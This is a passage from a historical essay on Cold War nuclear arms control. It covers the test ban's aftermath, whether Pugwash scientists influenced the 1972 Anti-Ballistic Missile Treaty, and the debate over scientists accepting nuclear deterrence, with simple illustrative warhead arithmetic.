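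The treaty greatly reduced fallout, the harm that the petition had described, but it mostly moved testing underground, and weapons development went on. Only one fully contained underground test had taken place before the 1958 Geneva conference. In the three decades after 1962, the year in which the nuclear powers tested the most weapons, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. France and China did not sign the treaty, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

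The same underground tests showed that the experts had badly underestimated their instruments. In 1963 James Brune and his colleagues reported that most earthquakes produced surface waves, which travel along the ground, five to ten times larger than those from explosions with similar short-period waves. Comparing surface waves with short-period waves could therefore identify events whose first motion nobody could read. This discovery came too late for the negotiators, but by the late 1960s existing stations could do roughly what the United States had wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network proposed at Geneva would have done about ten times better.

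### Did the scientists settle for too little?

The historian Paul Rubinson thinks scientists gave up a great deal for access to government, because they had to uphold nuclear deterrence to be heard. His *Redefining Science* (2016) argues that the American state withstood their challenge by treating science as a purely technical activity in the service of national security. His earlier dissertation, *Containing science*, found that officials questioned the loyalty of some scientists who made moral arguments, and answered technical arguments for disarmament by promoting scientists who had equally technical objections.

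In a 2011 article on the test ban, Rubinson argued that government scientists avoided moral claims after the Oppenheimer hearing, and that Pugwash also moved from moral to technical arguments in the hope of more influence. Their success then depended on solving the problem of detecting tests, and Teller could always raise another doubt. Rubinson thought Pauling, as an outsider, had the stronger case.

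Bridger disagrees. She points out that thousands of scientists signed petitions for a ban, while no organised group of scientists opposed it, so Teller did not speak for half of a divided profession. She also notes that Pauling's moral argument was about fallout, which contained underground tests do not produce, so a partial ban met his objection. The moral case against underground tests was a case for disarmament, possibly unilateral, and few advisers or voters were ready to go that far. Not all the advisers kept to technical points. Wiesner and York both argued that moral and political reasons for a complete ban outweighed the small technical obstacles.

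A complete ban was probably not achievable by July 1963. Khrushchev would not accept more than three inspections, and Congress was unlikely to approve a treaty with so few. Seaborg recalled that Kennedy wanted far more than the required two-thirds of the Senate to support a treaty. Bethe, who had wanted a complete ban, welcomed the partial one as a useful first step, and it was very likely the best available. The historian Vojtech Mastny, whom Bridger also cites, argues that no treaty was possible until the two governments had resolved larger Cold War quarrels.

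Rubinson's criticism is more persuasive about 1959 and 1960, when Eisenhower wanted an agreement but Romney's mistaken figures and Latter's theory that a cavity could muffle a test turned the talks into a dispute over seismology. Even so, a bolder moral argument might not have saved the talks, because the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane over its territory in May 1960, which wrecked relations between the two governments.

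Richards and Zavales make a related criticism without Rubinson's theory. Scientists can estimate the chance of detecting a small test, but governments kept asking technical experts to decide whether that chance was good enough, which is a political question. York made a similar point in 1963, while still giving expert advice. He told a Senate committee that the dilemma of growing military power and shrinking national security "has no technical solution".

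## Did Pugwash help bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences?

On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow. It limited missiles designed to destroy incoming missiles or their warheads before they reached their targets. Each country could use them to defend only its capital and one field of long-range missiles, which meant leaving most of its own people undefended. In 1974 the two governments cut the limit from two places to one.

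In *Communicators in the Cold War*, Kubbig (1996) describes missile defence as the field where Pugwash achieved its greatest success in arms control, and credits American scientists with "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position". The Americans did persuade some senior Soviet scientists, but it is much harder to show that those scientists persuaded Brezhnev's government.

### Why a missile defence can make war more likely

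By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were approaching mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. American scientists came to think that defending cities in this situation was dangerous, however harmless or even kind it seemed, because it would push the other side to build more missiles and make striking first more tempting in a crisis. They wanted strategic stability, a balance in which neither side gains by striking first or by building more weapons.

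Suppose, for example, that each side has 1,000 warheads and that a surprise attack destroys 80 per cent of the victim's, leaving 200. Without a defence, the attacker would be hit by all 200 in reply, which ought to deter the attack. If the attacker had 200 interceptors that each stopped a warhead 80 per cent of the time, they would stop 160 and 40 would get through. If the other side had instead fired first with all 1,000 warheads, the same interceptors would still have stopped only 160.

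| Warheads fired at the defended country | Stopped | Landing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a full first strike) | 160 | 840 |
| 200 (a reply from a force already hit) | 160 | 40 |
| 360 (a reply from a larger force already hit) | 160 | 200 |

The interceptors stop four-fifths of a weakened retaliatory strike but less than a sixth of a full attack, so they are most useful to a country that strikes first. Knowing this, its opponent might fire early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons.

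The opponent can also build more warheads. To land 200 again it needs 360 survivors, and if an attack still destroys 80 per cent of its force, it must own 1,800 warheads to begin with. In general,

N = (L + pI) / s

where N is the number of warheads a country needs, L the number it wants to land, I the number of interceptors it faces, p the chance that each one works, and s the share of its own force that survives an attack. The formula holds as long as the survivors outnumber the interceptors. Every extra interceptor obliges the opponent to build p/s more warheads, which in this example is four. The first side would then see 800 new warheads aimed at it and might well add to its own.

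The example assumes that each interceptor attacks a different warhead, that the interceptors and their radars survive, that the warheads arrive without decoys, and that an attack destroys the same share of a larger force. The last assumption makes a large difference, because the victim would need only 1,160 warheads if the attacker could destroy no more than 800. If each of the 200 surviving warheads travelled with four decoys that the radars could not distinguish from it, only about 40 interceptors would meet a real warhead, and 168 warheads would land.

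American physicists told senior Soviet ones that missile defences would be futile, because simple countermeasures such as decoys could defeat them, and harmful, because they would stimulate an arms race (Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*). These claims are compatible only because governments cannot be certain that a defence will fail; if they were, they would not need to respond to it. A military planner who does not know how good the other side's interceptors are will probably assume they are good and order enough missiles to overwhelm them.

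The claim about crises is weaker than the claim about the arms race. In the example, a country that strikes first is hit by 800 fewer warheads than if it strikes second, whether or not it has a defence. The defence only reduces the number that hit it after a successful first strike, from 200 to 40. Forty hydrogen bombs would still wreck any country, and most leaders would not risk them. The danger is that a leader might think his country could survive 40, or hope that the interceptors would do better than their designers expected.

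### How the argument reached Soviet scientists

The argument against missile defence came from the United States, which had built defences against Soviet bombers in the 1950s. Jack Ruina, an engineer who later ran the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, said in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that even imperfect bomber defences would have reduced the damage, since few Soviet bombers could reach America and return. Missiles with hydrogen bombs changed that. The Gaither study, a 1957 government review of American defences, convinced its staff director, Jerome Wiesner, that a major nuclear war would cause enormous loss of life "regardless of the magnitude of our defense effort". The army nevertheless proposed two missile defence systems after Sputnik, Nike-Zeus and Nike-X. According to *Stopping Sentinel*,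 scientific advisers and others inside the government successfully opposed both.

Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), which quotes Wiesner's recollection, treats these advisers as part of an epistemic community, a network of experts who share knowledge and policy aims and whom governments consult. In Adler's account, Americans worked out the theory of arms control among themselves, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. On this view, Pugwash was a channel through which the American side tried to convince the Soviet side of an idea it had already developed.

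The effort began at the twelfth Pugwash conference, in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. The published proceedings contain a paper on missile defence and the arms race by Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. The paper warned of the dangers of placing defences around large cities. Gell-Mann later remembered a third author, the economist Carl Kaysen, who had just left the White House. He also recalled that they gave the paper to the Soviet delegation first, out of courtesy.

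Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the Soviet group. Accounts of his views vary, but at Udaipur he seems to have been deeply sceptical. American scientists talked to him again at informal meetings that year, and by the end of the year he was more sympathetic. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which is based on Russian archives and interviews, collects most of the evidence for this change. Much of it comes from two American scientists who met Millionshchikov before and after he changed his mind.

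People can misjudge their own influence, but others also count Millionshchikov among the opponents of missile defence, along with the physicist Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme. One is the sociologist Metta Spencer, who interviewed hundreds of activists and academics about influence across the Iron Curtain (Spencer (2007), in *Pugwash and the Bomb*). Millionshchikov's change of mind would not have been easy. Soviet military doctrine still called for striking first if an American attack seemed imminent, so an argument about removing the temptation to strike first would have sounded strange in Moscow. In November 1964, while Millionshchikov was reconsidering, the Soviet army paraded what appeared to be a new interceptor missile, which western governments called Galosh.

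Soviet scientists could have read the case against missile defence in American journals. But American writers usually explained why defences were bad for the United States, which a Soviet reader might take as a reason to build them. In conversation, an American could explain why they would also be bad for the Soviet Union, and return to the point a few months later. The Soviet listener was also more likely to trust the sincerity of a scientist he had known for years than that of an American official.

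Pugwash's annual conference gave the scientists too little time together. At the Moscow conference in 1960, participants proposed a smaller Soviet–American study group on disarmament. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led the American side from 1962, and the group met from 1965 until 1975. Kubbig thinks the scientists needed such a group because Pugwash was too large to be effective, though the group would hardly have existed without Pugwash. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, calls the group a "bilateral offshoot of Pugwash".

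The National Security Archive holds a record of one of its meetings, apparently in Moscow in December 1967. Doty brought Wiesner, Ruina and Henry Kissinger, whose attempt to open talks with Hanoi had failed two months earlier. Millionshchikov chaired the Soviet side, which included Artsimovich, the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa and Georgi Arbatov, who directed a Moscow institute for the study of the United States. Several more Soviet men sat at the back, some for only part of the meeting, and did not join the discussion. The American agenda listed new technologies that "destabilize the strategic balance".

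### From Soviet scientists to Soviet leaders

The presence of the silent men at the back supports Evangelista's case. He argues that Soviet officials attended the December meeting, so their government could have learned the American argument even if no scientist ever wrote to Brezhnev. He also thinks a Soviet participant who worked for the KGB could have reported on the talks directly to the leadership.

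A few men decided the Soviet position on missile defence: Brezhnev, Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin and the members of an arms control commission. Scientists who went to Pugwash knew some of them personally or through their institutions, and had senior colleagues whom the leaders greatly respected. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them, which drew the attention of political leaders at home. Their disagreement is good evidence that the scientists were no longer repeating an official line, since there was evidently no settled one.

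It does not show what the leaders concluded. There is very little direct evidence that scientists took the argument to them. According to Russian Peace and Democracy's notes of a 1994 conversation, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994), Evangelista himself had found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope. Soviet leaders often discussed such matters without leaving a record, so the lack of records does not prove that the conversations never happened, but it is not evidence that they did.

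In September 1972, four months after the treaty was signed, Millionshchikov drafted a report to the Academy of Sciences justifying Soviet support for Pugwash. It explicitly credited Pugwash proposals with helping to produce six agreements, including the missile defence treaty, the test ban treaty and the convention on biological weapons. He wrote that Pugwash participants "can unofficially inform those government bodies" that dealt with the same problems through official channels. He was defending his own organisation to the body that paid for it, so he probably gave it too much credit. Spencer knows of no independent proof for most of his claims, but she finds abundant evidence for the one about missile defence.

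Western participants gave similar accounts. According to Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*, Artsimovich and Millionshchikov "helped bring their government around". In the 1980s a group of Soviet scientists also wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, recalling that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s. The letter is valuable evidence because it comes from the Soviet side, but the writers were asking for American help against a new American defence plan, so they had reason to remind their readers of an earlier success.

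Evangelista's best argument is that Soviet leaders came to understand the strategic objection to missile defence in the same years that their scientists were making it, and began to use it in public and in private talks with the Americans. But American officials were making the argument then too. In June 1967 President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, and urged him to accept limits on missile defence. This was three years after Udaipur, and Kosygin was not persuaded. When Soviet officials later took up the American reasoning, they may have believed it, or they may have found it a convenient way to signal that they wanted to negotiate.

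### Other reasons for Moscow to agree

Soviet leaders could have signed the treaty without accepting the theory. By 1972 their own missile defence projects had performed poorly, and internal assessments had concluded that the technology would not work. If they believed this, they gave up almost nothing by signing. Brezhnev and Kosygin also badly wanted an arms agreement of some kind, to improve relations with Washington. Adler adds that Soviet leaders feared the American lead in technology and the arrival of missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads, wanted formal recognition that they had caught up with the United States, and hoped to spend the savings on the civilian economy.

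Evangelista concludes that none of the Soviet motives was decisive without the strategic argument. The wish for an agreement was probably not enough by itself, because a government that still expected its defences to work would have been unlikely to give them up for good relations when it could have negotiated about something else.

Soviet pessimism about the technology is therefore the strongest rival explanation, but it overlaps with the scientists' influence. American scientists had told their Soviet colleagues that missile defences would fail and would also cause trouble, and leaders who wanted to know whether an interceptor could hit a warhead among decoys had to ask scientists. Some of the pessimism may have come through Pugwash, but most of it probably came from engineers who had watched the tests.

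A few Soviet scientists reached the same view without Pugwash. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, opposed missile defence in his 1968 essay *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence and Intellectual Freedom*. He could not attend a Pugwash meeting until after his release from internal exile in 1986, and Spencer thinks he never realised that Artsimovich, whom he had known since about 1951, was a possible ally. Sakharov was unusually independent, and he lost his secret work because of the essay. His example shows that a Soviet physicist could work out the argument alone, but Millionshchikov's career suggests that a cautious, well-connected physicist was more likely to accept it from people he trusted.

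Soviet strategy also changed more broadly during the 1960s, moving away from striking first in a crisis and towards keeping enough weapons to retaliate. This made limits on missile defence easier to accept, because a country that relies on retaliation has good reason to fear the other side's interceptors. The president of the Academy of Sciences, who must often have heard from Pugwash scientists, argued for deterrence at an important meeting on offensive weapons. But the main pressure for the change came from the military, whose generals did not attend Doty's meetings.

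### What the Americans wanted from the treaty

The claim that American scientists influenced Soviet leaders wrongly implies that Washington already agreed with the scientists. Most senior officers found the scientists' theory odd, because it seemed to mean that the United States should not defend its own cities even if it could.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims that governments pursue in arms talks: disarmament, stability and advantage. Johnson and McNamara wanted stability. They also wanted to avoid the cost of a race in missile defences while they were paying for the Vietnam War and new social programmes. Johnson feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone, so he needed the Soviet Union to hold back too. In the meantime his government planned Sentinel, a light defence with fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Hawaii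 and Alaska.

American scientists then campaigned in public, which Soviet scientists could not do. In the summer of 1968 a researcher named Mack, at the University of Washington, showed that at least seven of the first ten sites announced for Sentinel were very close to population centres. A local congressman put his report into the *Congressional Record*. People who might have ignored arguments about strategic stability objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. The strategist Herman Kahn, who supported missile defence, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who normally spoke in public opposed it.

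Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a system of a dozen sites meant mainly to protect missiles. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, wanted to go further. They thought American electronics and computing would produce a defence the Soviet Union could not match. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on money for the first phase of Safeguard, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew broke the tie.

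Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for twelve sites. They began to support a strict treaty because it would hold the Soviet Union to the one or two sites that Congress would allow the United States. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted strict limits because they thought defences were dangerous in themselves. In April 1970 the Americans proposed limiting each side to one or two sites, and the Soviet government accepted the principle at once.

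Then Congress seemed readier to pay for sites that protected missile fields, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the American delegation had to ask for four sites to the Soviet Union's one, and later for two to one. It dropped the demand for more sites only after Nixon and Kissinger decided that Moscow would insist on equal numbers. Kissinger had told Nixon in 1969 that the talks might preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

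American officials absorbed the scientists' own proposal into national strategy. Some accepted the theory that defences were destabilising. Others used it to stop the Soviet Union from building defences while American engineers continued their research, until Congress would provide more money. They made sure the treaty allowed some testing and did not forbid research. They also insisted, against the wishes of the Soviet delegates and many American supporters of the treaty, on a clause that let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it.

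American scientists may have done as much for the treaty through Congress as through Pugwash. Without the fight over the Sentinel and Safeguard missile defence systems, the Defense Department would probably have demanded twelve sites in 1970. Even if Pugwash helped persuade Brezhnev, he could not have signed a treaty that Washington had not offered.

### Grading the evidence

One case study, written to help philanthropists decide whether to fund Track II diplomacy, broke the usual argument for such talks into six claims and tested them on the missile defence story. It relies mainly on Evangelista's book. The two halves of the fifth claim received different grades, so they have separate rows here.

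| Claim about unofficial talks | Support from this case |
|---|---|
| They generate new policy ideas | None |
| They change what participants want | Strong |
| Participants would not have changed their minds otherwise | Weak |
| Participants then change their government's policy | Weak |
| They help the two governments share information | None |
| They build trust between participants | Strong |
| They advance solutions that both sides can accept | Weak |

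The claims graded strong concern dealings among scientists, while most of those graded weak concern scientists' dealings with governments. The author thought it about equally likely that all the technical advisers in Moscow had given up on missile defence and the leaders would have signed anyway, or that some advisers still believed in it and the scientists' warnings were crucial. She nevertheless called the treaty a big win for Track II diplomacy and proof that such talks can have very large effects.

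If the leaders were already inclined to sign the 1972 treaty, Pugwash made it more likely without deciding the matter. The study's odds put a rough upper limit on its role. If there was an even chance that the scientists' argument was needed, the chance that Pugwash was needed is below one in two, because the leaders could also have learned the argument from McNamara's officials or from Soviet scientists who never went to a conference. We can't tell from the surviving records how much lower it was.

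Another reader, who was writing a doctoral thesis on arms control agreements, asked whether the author meant that the talks were necessary or only helpful. He also warned that she might have picked the case because it turned out well. She replied that Pugwash was probably necessary for the Soviet side to propose extensive limits itself, but not for the treaty, since Moscow might have accepted an American proposal through bargaining. She defended her choice of case by saying she wanted to know how much such talks can achieve at their best, not how much they usually achieve. That is a reasonable aim, since a few large successes may account for most of the value of such work. But a donor would also need to know how many such talks fail, and one case is not enough to tell.

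The treaty's value is also disputed. Gell-Mann, in *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, said it had spared both countries "extra expense and extra instability". The Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present* describes it as removing one of the powerful drivers of the arms race. The case study's author was less impressed by its direct effects, because the Soviet stockpile went on growing quickly after 1972 and neither country had been about to build a defence against a full attack. She thought the main benefit was political. The treaty was part of the first set of agreements to limit the two countries' strategic weapons, and it made later talks easier. In it, the two governments endorsed deterrence rather than the abolition hoped for in the Russell–Einstein Manifesto.

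### The end of the treaty

In September 2001, a few days before the attacks on New York and Washington, Pugwash held a workshop in Como, Italy, on nuclear stability and missile defences, and later published the papers (Pugwash 2002). George Rathjens, who had sat beside Doty and Kissinger in Moscow in 1967, contributed one on the usefulness of nuclear weapons and missile defences. By then Pugwash was also giving space to the other side of the argument, and Walter Slocombe, a former senior Pentagon official, made the case for limited defences.

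The worked example helps explain why a limited defence can seem harmless. Suppose a small state has ten warheads and the defender has 40 interceptors of the same quality as before. The defender can fire four at each warhead, so each warhead's chance of getting through is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. Against a reply of 200 warheads from a large power, the same 40 interceptors would stop only 32. But the large power cannot be sure the defender will build no more than 40.

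On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave the treaty, using a withdrawal clause that Pentagon officials had insisted on thirty years before. The withdrawal took effect the following June. The United States then built a defence against small attacks, with 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. Russia still has the system around Moscow that the treaty allowed.

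American policy later became much more ambitious. On 27 January 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a shield to protect the whole country from attacks by major powers as well as small states. The order included interceptors in space, which the treaty had banned. In May he said the project, by then known as Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion and be working within about three years. Earlier that month China and Russia had issued a joint statement calling the plan destabilising, as Ruina and Gell-Mann had argued about missile defences at Udaipur.

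## Did working with governments lead Pugwash to accept nuclear deterrence?

When Ruina and Gell-Mann argued against missile defences at Udaipur in 1964, they assumed that the United States and the Soviet Union would keep nuclear weapons and should remain able to destroy each other with them. Most American participants in Pugwash reasoned this way by then, and Soviet participants were beginning to. A group of Japanese physicists objected that this meant abandoning the Russell–Einstein Manifesto.

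Governments' growing interest in Pugwash partly explains the change. But the idea of living with the bomb reached the conferences about two years before officials in Washington and London took much notice of them, and officials distrusted the idea's main advocate.

### Szilard's proposals for living with the bomb

By 1949, Leo Szilard, who had organised the 1945 petition to Truman, had given up hope of an early settlement. That year he published an article subtitled "An Appeal for a Truce Not a Peace". At the second Pugwash conference, in Lac-Beauport, Quebec, in the spring of 1958, he argued that the two blocs would have to live with the bomb for some time. He set out the full case in "How to Live with the Bomb and Survive", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in February 1960.

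Szilard thought neither government would give up its bombs soon, because neither could be sure that the other had done so. He expected that long-range rockets would soon make the situation safer in one respect, because once each side had enough of them out of reach of a surprise attack, neither could gain by attacking first. The remaining danger was that a quarrel over some smaller country would get out of hand. Threatening to kill everyone on the other side would be useless in such a quarrel, because carrying out the threat would be suicide, so nobody would believe it.

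He therefore proposed rules for using the bomb without a general massacre. A government that felt driven to use it would name a city, give the inhabitants time to leave, and destroy the empty buildings. It would then have to accept the loss of one of its own cities of about the same size.

The proposal makes the doubtful assumption that leaders who had just watched one of their cities burn would calmly stop after a limited exchange. But Szilard shared the manifesto's aim of preventing the death of whole populations, and he asked both governments to accept the same rules. He disagreed with the manifesto's claim that only renouncing war could achieve this aim.

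Japanese critics dated the change in Pugwash to about this time. Morita (2009), in *The Lives of Two A-bomb Scientists, Part 4*, reports that the physicist Shoji Sawada remembered that the idea of "coexisting with atomic bombs" had already appeared at the 1958 conference. Sawada, a Hiroshima survivor who later helped to organise Japanese meetings, joined Yukawa's circle only in the 1960s, so he was probably repeating what older colleagues had told him. However, his date matches the date of Szilard's argument at Lac-Beauport.

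### A small deterrent or none

Governments meanwhile said they wanted to get rid of weapons altogether. After Khrushchev's 1959 speech, general and complete disarmament became the official subject of talks at the United Nations, and in September 1961 American and Soviet negotiators published a joint statement of principles for it. The difficulty was cheating, because no inspector could promise to find every bomb in a country as large as the Soviet Union or the United States.

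Suppose that each side has 1,000 warheads and that inspectors might miss 50 of them. If both sides agree to go to zero, a country that cheats could have 50 warheads while the other has none, and it could then dictate terms. If both agree to keep 100, the cheat could have 150. The extra 50 would bring little advantage as long as most of the other country's 100 were on submarines or in other places where an attack could not destroy them, because a few dozen surviving warheads would be enough to ruin the cheat.

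Minimum deterrence is the policy of keeping only as many nuclear weapons as a country needs to retaliate after an attack. The British physicist Patrick Blackett argued publicly in 1962 for quickly cutting the American and Soviet arsenals to this level. In September of that year the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the United Nations that each superpower might keep a limited number of missiles until late in the disarmament process, and a year later he said they might keep them until the very end. People called the proposal the nuclear umbrella. The United States preferred cuts by equal percentages, which would have preserved its large lead for longer.

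Pugwash participants from both blocs took up minimum deterrence because it seemed to reconcile two deadlocked positions. Supporters of disarmament could accept it as a step towards their goal, since going from thousands of warheads to a hundred would remove most of the danger to people in other countries, while supporters of deterrence could accept it as a final arrangement. Szilard wrote in favour of it in March 1964, shortly before he died.

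The plan was attractive because its two kinds of supporter did not have to decide which of them was right, but this was also its weakness. Someone who thinks that the last hundred weapons keep the peace has no reason to give them up. The argument about cheating also gets stronger as the number of weapons falls, so it is strongest against the final step.

### The Japanese objection

Hideki Yukawa stayed out of public argument about nuclear weapons until the Bravo test of 1954. That April he told an American reporter that he was speaking out because "this is a problem of atomic energy versus mankind". *The Visit of Prof. Hideki Yukawa to Kochi* (2022) reproduces the article. Yukawa signed the manifesto in 1955, then led the Japanese group in Pugwash with two other physicists, Sin-itiro Tomonaga and Shoichi Sakata.

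In May 1962 they launched the Kyoto Conference of Scientists, a Japanese counterpart to Pugwash. Its first statement, signed by 21 people including the novelist Yasunari Kawabata, rejected "deterrence of war by means of nuclear weapons". Mizukawa's *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing* quotes the signatories' two reasons: rival countries would inevitably try to maintain and enlarge their power to retaliate, and the risk of war through misjudgement would grow.

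The first of these is a direct answer to minimum deterrence, and the arithmetic of the previous section shows why it matters. With no missile defences, a country that wants L warheads to land after an attack needs N = L/s warheads, where s is the share of its force that survives. If 100 must land and half the force survives, 200 warheads are enough. If the other side builds more accurate missiles and only a tenth would survive, the same country needs 1,000. A minimum therefore holds only while neither side gets better at destroying the other's weapons and leaders do not change their minds about how many must land, and Yukawa's group expected neither condition to last.

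The world's nuclear arsenals did grow, from roughly 38,000 warheads in the mid-1960s to about 70,000 in 1986, but this does not prove that the Japanese were right about the cause. McNamara's analysts calculated in the 1960s that about 400 one-megaton warheads would kill nearly a third of the Soviet population and destroy three-quarters of Soviet industry, and the United States already had several thousand strategic weapons. The superpowers were buying far more than retaliation required. A defender of minimum deterrence could reasonably say that nobody had tried it, though Yukawa could have answered that he had predicted they would not.

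Both sides of the argument about misjudgement drew on the Cuban missile crisis, which came five months after the first Kyoto statement. Yukawa later wrote that it was a terrifying experience in which the world had barely avoided nuclear war. When his group met again in May 1963, eleven scientists warned that the same thing could happen anywhere at any time, and that a few decision-makers were holding everyone else "hostage". Supporters of deterrence drew the opposite lesson, that fear of nuclear war had made both leaders back down. The crisis is evidence both that deterrence can work and that leaders took dangerous risks, and one case can't show how often deterrence would fail.

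Some Japanese participants saw reliance on nuclear weapons to prevent war as tantamount to betraying the spirit of the founding manifesto, according to research by the historian Akira Kurosaki that John Krige summarises in his review in the Evangelista and colleagues forum. Kraft and colleagues, summarising the same research, write that critics in Japan complained that Pugwash had turned the "balance of terror" into an "axiom of peace".

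The charge is partly fair. Deterrence depends on the manifesto's central premise, that neither side could win a nuclear war. Russell and Einstein concluded that people should stop preparing for such a war, whereas deterrence requires governments to prepare for it constantly and convince each other that they would fight it. But the manifesto also welcomed agreements short of abolishing war, and within five months of launching it, Russell wrote privately that nuclear weapons were preserving the peace. A participant who treated deterrence as temporary was closer to Russell's opinion in 1955 than Yukawa was.

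Yukawa and Tomonaga returned to the argument at a Pugwash symposium in Kyoto in August 1975, where they presented a declaration, *核抑止を超えて* ("Beyond Nuclear Deterrence"), addressed to everyone as a fellow member of the human race. They wrote that nearly twenty years of arms control had produced no result worth mentioning and that people should stop expecting it to solve the problem. In their view, arms control rested on the mistaken belief that deterrence could provide security, so anyone who wanted real disarmament had to discard that belief first.

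Many foreign participants disliked the text. Tomonaga then suggested showing them a five-hour documentary about the atomic bombings. Morita reports that the film eased the tension and that 28 participants eventually signed, including Americans and Britons but no Soviets. Sawada concluded that even scientists who knew how the weapons worked did not understand what it meant to use them. That may be right, but the signatures show only that the film moved people already attending a symposium in Kyoto, and a Soviet delegate, unlike a sympathetic American, could not sign without risk.

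### An American theory and its Soviet converts

Adler's account of how the American idea reached Moscow rests on his argument that the experts who developed it formed an epistemic community, because they shared moral principles, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy they wanted adopted. Many had worked in the wartime laboratories or attended summer studies for the armed forces, and others came from RAND. The strategist Colin Gray, whom Adler cites in *The emergence of cooperation*, dated their invention of modern arms control theory to between 1958 and 1960. The journal *Daedalus* published their work in a special issue in the autumn of 1960, and a 20,000-copy printing of a revised edition sold out. When Kennedy took office, several joined his government.

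Adler compares this process to evolution. Several ideas competed, politicians chose one that suited them, and it survived and spread because officials began to negotiate on the basis of it. In his account, the experts belonged to several factions that allied against their rivals, and some scientists who wanted disarmament supported arms control as a temporary measure. Even the peace movement sometimes helped to push disarmament aside for the time being.

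The theory fits the American side well. It also explains why western delegates, according to a study that Adler cites, often expected to win over their eastern colleagues by logical argument alone. The Soviet evidence is more mixed. The Americans worked to persuade Soviet participants, but in September 1962, more than a year before Udaipur, Gromyko had already proposed keeping some missiles. Soviet delegates may have begun to accept deterrence because their own government had moved, perhaps to meet the western objection about cheating. Analysts who followed Soviet military thinking saw little interest in arms control in the early 1960s and more after the Cuban missile crisis, which suggests that fear during the crisis was part of the reason for the change.

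Adler also says little about why the Japanese remained unpersuaded. Yukawa and Tomonaga were as good at physics as anyone in the American group, but they disagreed with it about how governments would behave once they relied on the bomb, and physics could not settle that. By Adler's definition, they were outside the community because they did not share its principles or its policy. This is true, but it means we can infer from the success of the American idea only which government backed it, not whether its experts knew more.

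Krige notes that Yukawa, like Wiesner, was saying at Pugwash what many people at home already believed, which complicates the view that the Japanese were the only independent thinkers there. Hostility to deterrence was widespread among the Japanese public and in much of the political elite, which had to manage American pressure to rearm. The Japanese government also relied on the United States for its security, so the Japanese participants could reject deterrence without having to say what would replace it.

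### Pressure from governments

Paul Rubinson's explanation focuses on the state. His *Containing science*, which covers the whole Cold War, describes three ways American scientists opposed nuclear weapons. Pauling, and later the astronomer Carl Sagan, appealed to the public. Rabinowitch worked through quiet, half-diplomatic contacts such as Pugwash. Bethe and Wiesner tried to restrain the arms race from inside the government. Officials adapted their methods to each. They questioned scientists' loyalty, promoted scientists who favoured the weapons, and sometimes absorbed dissent by adopting critics' arguments. Scientists also weakened their own position, because presenting themselves as objective and apolitical made it awkward to say that a policy was wrong. Rubinson calls the outcome the "consistent defeat" of their dissent.

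Pressure of this kind affected Pugwash. The Senate study of 1961 frightened donors, and the committee edged out its most outspoken members and sought participants whom ministers would respect. Most of those participants accepted deterrence, so inviting them changed the conferences without anyone having to convert Rotblat.

But government pressure cannot explain where the idea of accepting deterrence came from. Szilard had no government post to protect, Army security agents had followed him during the war, and the committee came to find him a nuisance. He argued for living with the bomb because he had concluded that nothing better was available. Russell reached a similar view in private in 1955, before Pugwash existed. Official interest made it much easier for this existing opinion to become the usual one within Pugwash.

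Whether scientists suffered "consistent defeat", as Rubinson says, also depends on what they wanted. Von Hippel (2025), speaking at a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima, listed the 1963 test ban, the 1972 missile defence treaty, the 1987 and 1991 treaties that cut nuclear missiles, and the 1996 comprehensive test ban as cases in which politicians had listened to scientists. Judged by the aim of reducing nuclear dangers, scientists won several times. But Rubinson is right if the aim was to stop governments relying on nuclear weapons, as Pauling and Yukawa wanted, because scientists lost that argument every time.

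### The interests of the advisers

The historian Benjamin Wilson doubts that the advisers opposed the arms race. His *Strange stability* (2025) argues that the early promoters of strategic stability falsely claimed to be objective, and that their reasoning kept the arms race going to the benefit of the military and its suppliers. According to Publishers Weekly's review, *Strange Stability*, Wilson presents evidence that the experts who advised the government and warned the public also worked on the weapons, for private companies or on federally funded projects, and so had a financial stake in them.

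In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, Wilson says strategists wanted to protect missiles first and developed the theory of stability later. The usual account is that the theory led them to conclude that missiles should be in silos and submarines. He says they also applied the theory loosely, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. The one recommendation they always made was more research and development, and he calls such people "R&D elites". Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, highlights Wilson's name for the resulting bargain, the "doctrine of development without deployment", under which scientists could oppose fielding a weapon and still receive money to work on it.

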